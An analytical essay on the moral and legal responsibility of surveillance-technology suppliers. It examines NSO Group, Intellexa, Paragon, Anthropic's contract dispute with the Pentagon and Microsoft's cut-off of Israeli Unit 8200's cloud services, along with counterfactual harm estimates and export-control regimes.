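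| Being directly linked to harm through a business relationship | Police misuse general equipment in a way the seller did not encourage and had taken care to prevent | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, try to gain influence if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails |

A company that is only linked to harm does not have to provide a remedy itself, although it may choose to. A vendor therefore has a lot to gain from describing itself as only linked to harm. Guidance from the UN human rights office makes this difficult in some cases. It gives the example of a company that contributes to harm by giving a government data about internet users, which the government then uses to trace and prosecute dissidents. The company in that example does not arrest anyone, and the government might have obtained the data by other means.

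A company can also move from one category to another. John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, wrote in 2017 that contributing to harm and being linked to it lie on a continuum. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or facilitated the harm, how far it knew or should have known about it, and how good its efforts were to prevent it. The seller of general equipment in the table may start out linked to the abuse. If it learns of the abuse and keeps supplying upgrades without doing anything about it, it comes closer to contributing.

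The counterfactual argument has some force here, because a tool that adds nothing to what the police can do has enabled less. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has parallel guidelines for multinational companies. Under its guidance, a contribution must be substantial, and one factor in judging this is how much the company's activity increased the risk of harm. A vendor with good evidence that its customer already had an equivalent tool might therefore argue that it was only linked to the abuse. But it would still have to use whatever influence it had over the customer, because that duty applies even to companies that did not contribute to the harm.

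Governments that follow the OECD guidelines must run offices called national contact points, which hear complaints against companies. In 2013 human rights groups complained about Gamma, which sold the FinFisher spyware, and about another surveillance company, Trovicor. In 2014 the British office found that Gamma had breached the human rights guidelines. The German office refused to investigate the allegations against Trovicor and offered only mediation about how the company managed risk. These offices cannot fine a company or order it to compensate anyone.

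## Checking what the developer knows and controls after delivery

Spyware vendors have to stay involved after a sale, whereas a company that sells the police a camera may never deal with them again. This is because spyware stops infecting phones once Apple, Google or WhatsApp repairs the flaw it relies on. Berger describes the business as selling the exploitation of such flaws "as a service". The vendor therefore makes a new decision at each update and renewal, when it knows more about its customer than it did at the first sale.

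NSO Group built three tools in succession to infect phones through WhatsApp. WhatsApp disabled the first, Heaven, in 2018 and the second, Eden, after detecting it in May 2019. According to a WhatsApp court filing described in CyberScoop's *NSO Group used WhatsApp exploits after the messaging app sued*, NSO then developed a third, Erised, and used it until at least May 2020, about seven months after WhatsApp sued. The NSO employees who worked on Erised could not rely on what the company had believed about its customers when it first sold to them.

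### A new decision at every renewal

Suppose a vendor thinks at first that there is a 10% chance that a customer will use its spyware on critics of the government. If the customer does, there is a 60% chance that a credible report of abuse will appear within a year. If it doesn't, the chance of such a report is 2%. When a report does appear, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the chance that the customer is abusive at:

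(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) = about 77%

Suppose also that an abusive customer would hack 200 critics a year, and that a customer whose vendor refuses has an 80% chance of finding an equally good product after six months. An abusive customer that was refused would then hack an expected 80 critics during the year, so a one-year licence adds 120. Allowing for the chance that the customer isn't abusive, the first licence adds an expected 12 victims and the renewal adds 92. The customer is as likely to find another supplier in both years, but the renewal does nearly eight times as much expected harm because the vendor has learned that the customer is more likely to be abusive.

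The chance that a rival would replace the vendor can change too. A customer may need longer to switch once its officers have trained on one system, or less time if it has spent the year talking to rivals. When WhatsApp fixes a vulnerability, a rival that relied on it has no working product to offer until it finds another vulnerability. A vendor that wants to argue at renewal that someone else would step in needs to estimate that chance again.

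An update usually goes to every customer, so withholding it would also hurt police forces that use the product lawfully. Ending one customer's licence affects only that customer, and vendors can do this regularly as licences come up for renewal. NSO charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to its WhatsApp tools, according to expert testimony quoted in The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*. Under such a licence, even a vendor that feels bound by its contract has to wait at most a year to cut off a customer. A researcher who has posted working code online can't cut off individual users, though she can still decide whether to publish improvements.

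### NSO's account of its safeguards

NSO Group says it licenses Pegasus only to vetted intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which operate it themselves. According to its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2024), the company scores each country from 1 to 100, based on published ratings of factors such as press freedom, corruption and the rule of law. It raised the minimum score for doing business from 20 to 25 in 2021, and keeps a list of 58 countries to which it will not sell. It also says it turned down about 10% of potential new business between 2021 and 2023 because of human rights concerns.

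NSO's customers must promise to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime, and not to target people for their political opinions. They must also tell NSO about any misuse they discover. NSO reviews each customer every year, and it may also audit riskier customers on site or limit how many phones they can infect. The company says it can suspend or end service to a customer that breaks the rules, and that it has done so.

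NSO's commitments are more detailed than those most of the trade has published. But a score for a whole country can't distinguish the police who investigate kidnappings from the secret police, although NSO says it also considers the agency and its mission. The threshold is also low, since a country scoring 26 out of 100 could still qualify. And much of the system relies on customers to report their own misuse, which an agency that hacks journalists on purpose is unlikely to do.

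### Who ran the system that targeted WhatsApp users

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 over an operation that had used WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 devices. The alleged victims included journalists, human rights activists and diplomats. The case produced sworn testimony about who does what when a government uses Pegasus, which outsiders had mostly had to guess at until then.

A customer only had to enter a phone number and press "Install", according to a former employee of an American affiliate of NSO. Yaron Shohat, who later became chief executive, testified that installation through WhatsApp was "a matter for NSO and the system to take care of". Another executive said that NSO obtained the WhatsApp accounts that Pegasus used, and set up and controlled the servers that infected phones and delivered the data. WhatsApp's lawyers concluded that the customers' role was "minimal".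 NSO replied that only its clients operate the system, and that its staff have no access to the intelligence those clients gather.

Both sides could be partly right. WhatsApp's lawyers picked the quotations, and a company can control a process through its software without any employee watching a particular hack. The testimony is consistent with customers choosing whom to hack and reading the results while NSO supplied and ran everything in between. If so, NSO's comparison of itself to a car manufacturer fails, because a car manufacturer doesn't drive customers to the addresses they enter. But the testimony doesn't show that anyone at NSO knew a particular number belonged to a journalist.

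In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable under federal and California hacking laws and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. She also imposed sanctions over NSO's conduct in disclosing evidence, as EPIC's *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers* (2024) recounts. Her ruling concerned what NSO had done to WhatsApp, and the case did not settle whether NSO also shares responsibility for what governments did with the messages.

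### The award, the injunction and the failed contempt claim

In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Hamilton found the punitive award excessive and in October reduced it to nine times the compensation (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The new total of about $4.4 million was less than NSO had charged for some one-year licences, so the money alone would hardly deter a vendor of that size.

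The permanent injunction that Hamilton issued at the same time could harm NSO more. It bars the company from making or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp and from creating accounts there. NSO must also destroy its existing code for WhatsApp and disable customers' access, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026). Such an order makes sense only if a vendor can access its customers' systems, or at least stop serving them. However, Hamilton did not extend the injunction to NSO's government customers or Meta's other products.

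NSO has appealed the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages. Both sides were still filing arguments in mid-2026. By then the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, had submitted a brief against the company, which it describes in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

NSO also changed owners. According to Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025), in *Spyware maker NSO Group confirms acquisition by US investors*, the company confirmed in October 2025 that an American group had invested tens of millions of dollars and taken control. The Israeli press named the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds as the group's leader. A month later NSO appointed David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel, as executive chairman. Shohat and the co-founder Omri Lavie have since left. Anyone relying on NSO's safeguards has to ask whether the new owners will keep promises made by others, particularly if they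 bought the company expecting it to grow.

On 8 June 2026 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said it was asking the court to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. Meta also said it had disrupted new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab accused NSO of treating American courts "as something to bypass".

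On 16 October, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp had relied on a statement by one Meta investigator, who linked 23 new accounts to NSO using technical signs that he did not fully disclose. The company feared that explaining its methods would help spyware makers avoid them. Hamilton wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail, and that its evidence did not meet the "clear and convincing" standard for contempt. She did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, who said that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry".

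Krapiva has identified a real problem, but a judge can hardly punish a company on evidence it has had no chance to examine. Apple dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024, partly because it feared exposing security information. If the companies best able to catch a vendor can't safely prove what they know, the vendor's own records become much more important.

### Intellexa's view of its customers' systems

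A leaked training video from mid-2023 suggests that Intellexa's staff could see much of what its customers were doing. Intellexa's spyware, Predator, stores the data it collects on a server in the customer's own country, but in the video an instructor connects to one of these systems with TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-access program. When a colleague asks whether it is a test system, the instructor answers that it is a live "customer environment". Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) describes a control panel in the video that lists at least ten apparent customers under code names.

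For half an hour the instructor browses the customer's logs. They show an apparently failed attempt to infect the phone of someone in Kazakhstan, along with the phone's internet address and software versions. Amnesty found no sign in the video that the customer had approved the connection. It also believes that Intellexa's staff could have reached the part of the system that stores material taken from targets.

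*Sanctioned spyware maker Intellexa had direct access to government espionage victims* (2025) includes an innocent explanation from someone in the spyware industry, who said that customers allow a TeamViewer connection for as long as a repair takes and supervise it. Careful firms may work this way, and technicians do need some access to fix faults. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, said through a lawyer that he had not "operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else", but did not answer the specific findings.

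The video makes it hard for Intellexa to claim that it had no way of finding out who the target in Kazakhstan was. Its staff could have noticed, for example, that a customer was trying to infect phones in a country where that customer had no obvious reason to operate. But the video doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew who the target was, since the logs on screen showed no name or phone number. In January 2026, after finding Predator on the phone of an Angolan journalist, Amnesty asked Intellexa how it checks for human rights risks. Intellexa had not replied when Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026) came out the following month.

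### Paragon's break with Italy

A post by gm0stache recounts that Paragon, an Israeli vendor, ended its customer relationship with Italy over abuse of its product Graphite. Researchers had confirmed that someone used Graphite against members of Italian civil society. Italy is a democracy and a member of the European Union, so a vendor that vetted customers only by country would probably have rated it safe.

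The break shows that a vendor can give up a government client. It is weaker evidence that Paragon's own checks work, because it came after outsiders had exposed the abuse. Paragon also had a commercial reason to protect its reputation. Berger cites reports that the company had tailored its business to American law and interests. The American authorities later reactivated a contract with Paragon, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US deportation agency, has reportedly obtained Graphite. A vendor can cut off a customer both out of disapproval and to impress a bigger customer. An outsider could judge which reason matters more by how the vendor responds when a scandal involves its most valuable client.

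### Five questions for a vendor

| Question | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the targets? | A statement that customers operate the product | Contracts, server records and testimony about who carries out each step |
| What can the vendor see or log? | A policy that staff don't look | An inspection of what staff are able to open |
| What would trigger a cut-off? | A clause forbidding "misuse" | A written threshold, a deadline and a named person who decides |
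| Has a cut-off ever happened? | A single total | Dates, reasons and the number of customers |
| Who verifies the answers? | The vendor's own report | An outsider who can read the logs and publish the findings |

The customer usually chooses the targets, but vendors can narrow the choice. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NSO's lawyer told the court that Pegasus "was licensed for territories and it can only be used in those territories". NSO also says it can cap the number of infections. NSO can't learn from these limits whether a number belongs to a journalist, but they affect who is at risk. A vendor that lets an embattled government hack phones abroad has made a decision that puts exiles at risk, even if it never learns their names.

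In 2021, NSO said publicly of Pegasus that it "has no visibility into its usage." The Wire, an Indian news site, contrasted this with the company's confident denials that a leaked list of phone numbers was connected to its customers' targets. A vendor that can't see whom its customers hack shouldn't be able to rule anyone out unless it has asked those customers.

A vendor's contract can make it hard to cut off a customer. In 2022 a source close to NSO told AFP that BRG, a consultancy then overseeing the fund that owned NSO, had wanted the company to stop some of its work for customers. The source said NSO was legally obliged to continue "unless they misuse the system" (Al-Monitor, 2022). If the contract requires proof of misuse and the customer holds the evidence, the vendor may never be free to cut off service during the contract. But the vendor wrote or agreed to those terms, and could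 have reserved the right to suspend service when it received a credible complaint.

NSO admitted disconnecting ten customers for abusing Pegasus, according to a November 2024 TechCrunch headline reproduced by Access Now. One of the abuses involved Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Villpress' *NSO Group's 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism* notes that NSO reported three investigations, one termination and $20 million of refused business for 2024. These cases are evidence that NSO's rules have some effect, but without knowing how many customers abused the product, nobody can tell whether the ten disconnections were most of the cases or a small fraction of them.

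In its next report, published in January 2026, NSO gave no such figures and did not say how many customers it had. The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* reports that NSO presented its submission to the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic initiative on commercial hacking tools, as a sign of responsible conduct. British and French officials replied that they had not invited the company and that making a submission did not mean a company was a responsible actor.

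Independent verification is the weakest part of the system. In a 2021 letter published by Amnesty International, a group of human rights organisations wrote that they could not tell whether NSO's promised audits had begun, or whether the auditors would be independent and have full access. Courts have struggled too, and Israel's government reportedly seized NSO documents before the American court could see them, according to Cyber Daily's *NSO Group entirely responsible for operating Pegasus spyware, not clients* (2024). Groups such as Citizen Lab do most of the checking, by examining phones whose owners already suspect something. In July 2026 Reuters reported on their finding that someone had allegedly used Pegasus to hack a former lawmaker who had investigated spyware for the European Union.

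### The objection that oversight would breach secrecy

Vendors reply that they can't watch their customers without betraying them. NSO Group says intelligence agencies are often forbidden to tell a private company how they use its tools, or are extremely reluctant to. An agency tracking a terrorist cell has good reason not to show the suspects' names to a foreign firm whose employees could leak them, sell them or pass them to their own government. More oversight could also harm the victims, because a vendor's staff who read a journalist's messages to find out whether a customer is wrongly spying on her would expose those messages to even more strangers.

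Yuval Sasson, an Israeli lawyer whom Berger interviewed, adds that it is unfair to hold vendors responsible for governments they cannot supervise. He contrasts them with banks, which must help prevent money laundering but also have the authority to refuse an account. He says regulators give spyware companies the responsibility without that authority, and judge them afterwards by whether a customer gets caught. Israel's secrecy rules can also prevent a vendor from using the documents it needs to defend itself in a foreign court.

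Sasson's comparison partly undermines his argument, because a vendor can refuse a customer too, and it can let a licence expire without a regulator's permission. Oversight can also be useful without a live view of targets. The system could keep a tamper-proof log at the customer's premises, and the licence could require the customer to give an independent inspector access to it. When a journalist complains, the inspector would check whether her number is in the log and tell the vendor only whether the customer had broken the contract.

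Waiting for complaints would miss people who never discover they were hacked, so the inspector would also need to check cases at random. Suppose a customer has hacked 200 people, ten of whom are critics with no link to any crime. An inspector who picks 30 files at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. She still has to recognise the abuse, which is difficult if officers have invented a terrorism charge for each critic. An agency could also refuse to let her in. That refusal wouldn't prove abuse, but the vendor would know before deciding whether to renew the contract that it can't check for abuse.

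### Choosing not to know

Some vendors can't see abuse because they designed the product that way. Whether this reduces their blame depends largely on why they did it. Designers of encrypted messaging apps also prevent themselves from reading what users send, and most people admire them for it because it protects the users. When a spyware vendor can't see what its customer collects, this protects some of the people being spied on from the vendor's own staff, but it mainly protects the customer from scrutiny and the vendor from having to act.

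If a vendor's managers rejected an audit log because its contents might force them to drop a client, they are to blame for that decision, and their resulting ignorance seems to be no excuse. It would not excuse them under Lepora and Goodin's formula either, which counts what a contributor should have known as well as what it knew. A court that requires precise knowledge of the crime may still acquit the vendor.

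Choosing not to know may still be less bad than knowing and carrying on. A manager who avoided looking might have ended the contract if she had been shown the evidence, whereas one who read it and renewed anyway has shown that it didn't change her mind. A vendor's response to outside evidence shows which kind of manager it has. Once a newspaper or research lab has named the victims, the vendor knows about them, whatever its software lets it see, so if it renews the contract, it does so knowingly.

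### Why safeguards and making no difference conflict

Vendors often claim both that their safeguards protect people and that refusing a sale would change nothing because a rival would step in. These claims are hard to reconcile. Cutting off an abusive customer protects people only if the customer can't immediately replace the product, and in that case supplying it exposed those people to harm they would otherwise have escaped, at least for a while.

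The threat of a cut-off has the same problem. Suppose that abusing the product is worth *g* to a customer, that the vendor will detect the abuse and end the service with probability *q*, and that losing the product would cost the customer *L*. If the customer weighs only these, the threat deters it when:

*qL* > *g*

If the buyer can instantly get an equally good substitute at the same price, *L* is zero, and even a vendor certain to catch every abuse would deter nobody. The threat works only if a replacement would be slow to obtain, more expensive or worse. But those are also the conditions under which refusing the original sale would have spared people from being hacked.

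A vendor can escape the contradiction by claiming that its product does less harm than a rival's would, as NSO does when it points to Russia and China. Limits on territory or on the number of infections could make that true even if a customer that was cut off could switch to a rival at once. But the vendor is then claiming to make a difference for the better, and it has to show how many critics its customers hacked, how many its limits spared, and how many the rival's customers hacked. A company can't make this comparison if it has designed its system so that it can't count the critics its own customers hacked.

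## Choosing what to do when the state is already capable

The counterfactual state capacity argument is strongest when the customer is a rich state with skilled agencies and several competing suppliers. If one developer refuses, the agency can hire another company or use its own engineers. The developer still has at least five options: refuse, supply the tool with limits on its use, supply it without limits and rely on the law, stay and press for restraint, or leave and speak out.

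### What speaks for and against each option

A developer that refuses a contract takes no part in what follows. On both Gardner's and Kutz's accounts of complicity, this matters even if a rival quickly accepts the work. Refusing may also delay the agency or cost it money. But the developer gives up the good its tool would have done, such as finding kidnapped children, and any say in how the agency behaves. When a cautious company refuses, the work may also go to a reckless one, which is the problem George the chemist faced.

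A developer can limit how its tool is used, which in theory lets the police search for kidnappers without also helping them find journalists' sources. It can write the limits into the contract or build them into the product. A contract clause does nothing until somebody notices a breach and acts on it. A product that blocks certain requests avoids this problem, but its designers can't foresee every case, and it may block something urgent and lawful. The agency may also reject any limits, since it can buy from other suppliers.

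The democratic argument for relying on the law is that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Judges also have more practice than engineers at weighing a suspect's privacy against a victim's safety. However, surveillance law often lags behind technology. American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, although the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the police generally need one to get such records from a phone company. The law can also change, so a supplier that agrees to any lawful use is agreeing to uses that the government legalizes later.

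Staying inside makes sense for someone with a realistic chance of changing the work. If the engineer on a team of 20 resigned, she would spare five people while her employer looked for a replacement. If she stayed, she might win a rule that spares 40. Staying would then spare more people on average if her chance of winning the rule exceeded 5/40, or 12.5%. She should count only the chance she adds, because a colleague might win the same rule without her. If a year passes and nothing changes, she should lower her estimate. People in her position are often slow to do so, because the estimate is also their reason for keeping a well-paid job.

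She could change what the public and other suppliers know by leaving and speaking out, which a quiet resignation would not do. But she may never work in the industry again, and she could go to prison if the work is classified. Her knowledge would also start to go out of date the day she left.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the AI company, supplied its model Claude to the American military under a contract that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term, and two days later the company refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this timeline from a later court opinion.

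Anthropic objected to mass surveillance because it considered monitoring citizens at large inherently undemocratic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance*. Amodei argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that fully autonomous weapons need guardrails that don't exist yet. He added that, as far as the company knew, neither exception had held back the military's use of Claude. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it supported every other lawful use for national security and did not want a part in operational decisions, which it called "the role of the military".

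The government's main reason was that it couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed. According to the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation under way overseas.

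That is a serious concern, whatever one thinks of surveillance. An army has to know in advance when a tool it plans around will stop working, and the overseas dispute suggests that even two short exceptions need interpreting at bad moments. But this is a better reason to buy from another company than to formally determine, as Hegseth did on 3 March, that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". The label also lets the department stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Amodei said the government had never before applied it to an American company. On 6 March officials ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended on 2 September.

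Anthropic challenged two parallel designations in two courts. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld one by two to one. The majority accepted that Claude posed a risk of the kind the law covers. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling conflicts with a northern California federal court's decision on the other designation, and that it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s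 Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case concerns whether the government may exclude such a supplier, not whether Anthropic was right to insist on its terms.

The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI on the same day Hegseth announced the designation. Amodei later wrote that even OpenAI had called the deal confusing. The deal is good evidence that a substitute was available, though the 180 days allowed for removing Claude suggest that officials expected the switch to take months.

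It is harder to judge whether the substitute was less restricted. According to Amodei, the department had said it would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", so OpenAI presumably faced the same demand. But two companies can sign the same clause and deliver models that refuse different things. To compare them, an outsider would need to see the full contracts, know who settles disputes about them, and test what each model will do for a military user. If OpenAI kept equivalent limits, Anthropic's refusal lost it the business without harming anyone's privacy, but if OpenAI kept none, the refusal moved the work to a supplier that would do more.

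The harm at stake is also uncertain. The government demanded to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, which doesn't prove that it had a mass surveillance programme ready. And Anthropic's exception covered only Americans, so it didn't protect foreign journalists.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Sources in the unit summed up the project as "a million calls an hour", and up to 8,000 terabytes of data was stored in a Dutch data centre, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Israel could already intercept the calls, but Azure gave it room to keep them, so officers could go back and listen to people they had no reason to suspect when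 the calls were made.

On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. He said its investigators had looked only at business records and never opened the ministry's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not see.

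By then the unit had probably moved most of its data. Ynet reports a hasty transfer soon after the Guardian published, possibly to Amazon, though neither Amazon nor the army responded to questions. The army said it had backed everything up in advance, according to All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit’s cloud access*. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off did no harm, and the newspaper added that the army could intercept communications by its own means long before Microsoft helped it. The official statements deserve some suspicion, since an intelligence service has good reason to deny that a public rebuff harmed it.

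A filing in an American criminal case suggests that Microsoft's decision to block a service hindered Israeli authorities a little. The defendant, Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, is accused of taking part in the attacks on Israel of 7 October 2023, and the evidence includes six recorded phone calls. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026) reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the service that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies.

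If the filing is accurate, the backups missed some files, and a year later nobody had recovered them. But the Shin Bet is a different agency from Unit 8200, so the unit's own losses may have been different. Refusing can also do harm. According to the filing, the calls that Microsoft made inaccessible included possible evidence about a massacre, and a company that never looks at its customer's files can't separate those calls from the calls of people suspected of nothing.

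By May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Data Center Dynamics' *Investigation confirms IDF uses AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure* reports that military intelligence was already storing surveillance data on Gaza's population with Amazon. Leaked documents suggest that in early 2024 the army uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to try Amazon's face recognition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*.

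Those earlier projects came before the cut-off, so they can't count as replacements for Azure, but they help to explain why replacement was easy. A customer that already has an account with a rival doesn't need to find a supplier, negotiate a contract or train its staff. For storing calls, the replacement version of the argument seems largely right, with a delay of weeks or months.

### What the refusals achieved

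Neither refusal caused much delay. In Microsoft's case, the newspaper story caused most of the disruption, since the data started moving about seven weeks before the company acted. A journalist's source may therefore have delayed the unit more than Microsoft did.

The consequences for the companies were very different. Anthropic put a $200 million contract at risk and lost access to other companies' defence work. Microsoft kept most of its business. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid welcomed the decision but complained that it affected only a few services to one unit. According to Globes, the ministry will probably renew its contract with Microsoft at the end of 2026, on a smaller scale. The head of Microsoft Israel and several other managers left after an internal review of their dealings with the ministry. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*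 says the company feared that other units were breaking its terms and that the local office was ignoring the breaches.

The customers did not accept stricter terms. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine and its partners, republished by Transcend, Israel's Project Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon forbids the companies to restrict how the state uses their products, even when that use breaks their terms of service. If the recordings did go to Amazon, they went to a company that had agreed not to impose restrictions like Microsoft's. Microsoft did tighten its own procedures. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it promises better checks before it signs national security contracts and describes a channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously.

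The clearest gain was in public knowledge. A newspaper's anonymous sources became harder for Israel to dismiss once its own supplier found supporting evidence in its accounts. Anthropic's refusal started a national debate about a clause in a procurement contract, and the lawsuit put the government's reasons on record, where voters and legislators can examine them.

Other companies have mostly not followed. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity. After Microsoft's decision, EFF, an American digital rights group, urged Google and Amazon to do at least as much. The following April, EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026) accused both of choosing to look the other way. Amazon says it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* describes the data analysis company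 Palantir as proud of its ties with the Israeli army.

Punishment may also discourage imitators. In Glover's spiral, each refusal prompts others, but a government that blacklists the first company to refuse gives the rest a reason not to follow. An executive who watched both disputes could conclude that a company can bear the consequences of withdrawing a few services from a foreign military, but not those of arguing with its own government.

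### Whether a careful supplier is better than a careless one

Many developers who sell to a capable state say that the work will go ahead anyway, so a careful supplier should do it. This argument holds only if the supplier's limits stop some abuse that a rival would have allowed, and having good rules is not enough to do that. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) was already saying that its terms of service bound the Israeli ministry. Those terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, yet the call project reportedly grew out of a meeting in 2021, and nobody enforced the ban until a newspaper described the project. For most of that time, a supplier with no rules would have done about the same harm.

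Anthropic has better evidence that its limits restrict users, because its opponent, the government, complained that Claude had refused requests from government users. But refusing a request doesn't necessarily prevent an abuse. Someone would have to find out what the users wanted, whether it was wrong, and whether they then got it another way.

A product's safeguards can prevent far fewer improper searches than they block if officers can do the blocked searches another way. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 improper searches a month with a careless supplier's product. A careful supplier's product blocks 400 of them, and officers then do 300 of the 400 by hand or with another tool. A log would show 400 blocked searches, but the careful supplier's product has prevented only 100. If officers can redo all 400, it has prevented none, though it has slowed them down.

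Good evidence that a careful supplier makes a difference would include a log that an outsider has checked, a sample of refused requests followed up to see what the agency did next, and uses that the supplier stopped before any journalist knew of them. A comparison with what similar agencies do with a less careful rival's product would also help. A contract clause that lets the supplier cut off an agency is not evidence until the supplier has used it.

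Evidence of this kind will be scarce among the suppliers that a capable state keeps. A state that can choose its suppliers will tend to drop companies whose limits get in its way, so the careful suppliers it keeps may be the ones whose care makes no difference. Anthropic's case fits this pattern, because the government called it a risk partly because of restrictions that stopped Claude from doing certain tasks. A supplier that has kept a powerful customer happy for ten years should check when it last refused one of that customer's requests.

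An agency may, however, want limits on how it uses surveillance tools, because its lawyers worry about rogue officers or because it will have to defend its methods in court. A careful supplier can do a great deal of good with such an agency's help. Before signing a contract, a developer could test whether the agency wants limits by asking it to accept an outside inspector. The agency's agreement would be stronger evidence than a promise to obey the law.

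### Rules that cover every supplier

A government that controls exports can stop many suppliers at once, which no single company can do. Suppose ten companies could serve a foreign police force and each has an independent 30% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If one company refuses, that chance falls only to 96%. If a rule stops eight of the ten, it falls to 51%. With these invented figures, an engineer could be right that her own refusal is nearly useless and still have a strong reason to campaign for a rule.

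The broadest rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each controls their export under its own law. In 2013 they added equipment for monitoring internet networks and systems for creating, delivering and commanding intrusion software. Security researchers protested that the wording could stop them from warning foreign colleagues about flaws, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks. The United States' version took effect only in 2022.

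The Wassenaar Arrangement has large gaps. It isn't a treaty, each member decides for itself which licences to grant, and any member, including Russia, can block a change to the control lists. China and Israel are not members, although Israel bases much of its own control list on Wassenaar's.

The European Union's dual-use regulation, in force since September 2021, goes further. Under Article 5, a government can require a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a risk must tell the authorities. This makes it riskier for a vendor to know nothing about its customers, but a vendor that checks badly may have nothing to report. National officials still make the decisions, so a company can look for the most lenient of 27 governments. The regulation also requires no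 licence for most sales between EU countries, so a Greek agency could buy spyware from an Italian firm without one.

The regulation defines these products as "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". Spyware fits that description, but a general cloud service does not, even when an army uses it to store intercepted phone calls. Export control was therefore of little use against Unit 8200's use of Azure.

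Governments are the customers for commercial hacking tools, and the Pall Mall Process is an effort to change how they behave. Britain and France started it in February 2024 to deal with the spread of these tools. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments have backed. They pledge to supervise their own agencies' use of the tools, consider a vendor's conduct when buying, use export controls and support victims. If enough governments did so, a careless vendor would lose its best customers, which might deter it more than a fine would.

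But the code is voluntary, with no inspector and no penalty for breaking it. Israel, where many vendors are based, did not sign. A state can also sign and keep hacking its critics, and outsiders would still learn of this from a victim's phone.

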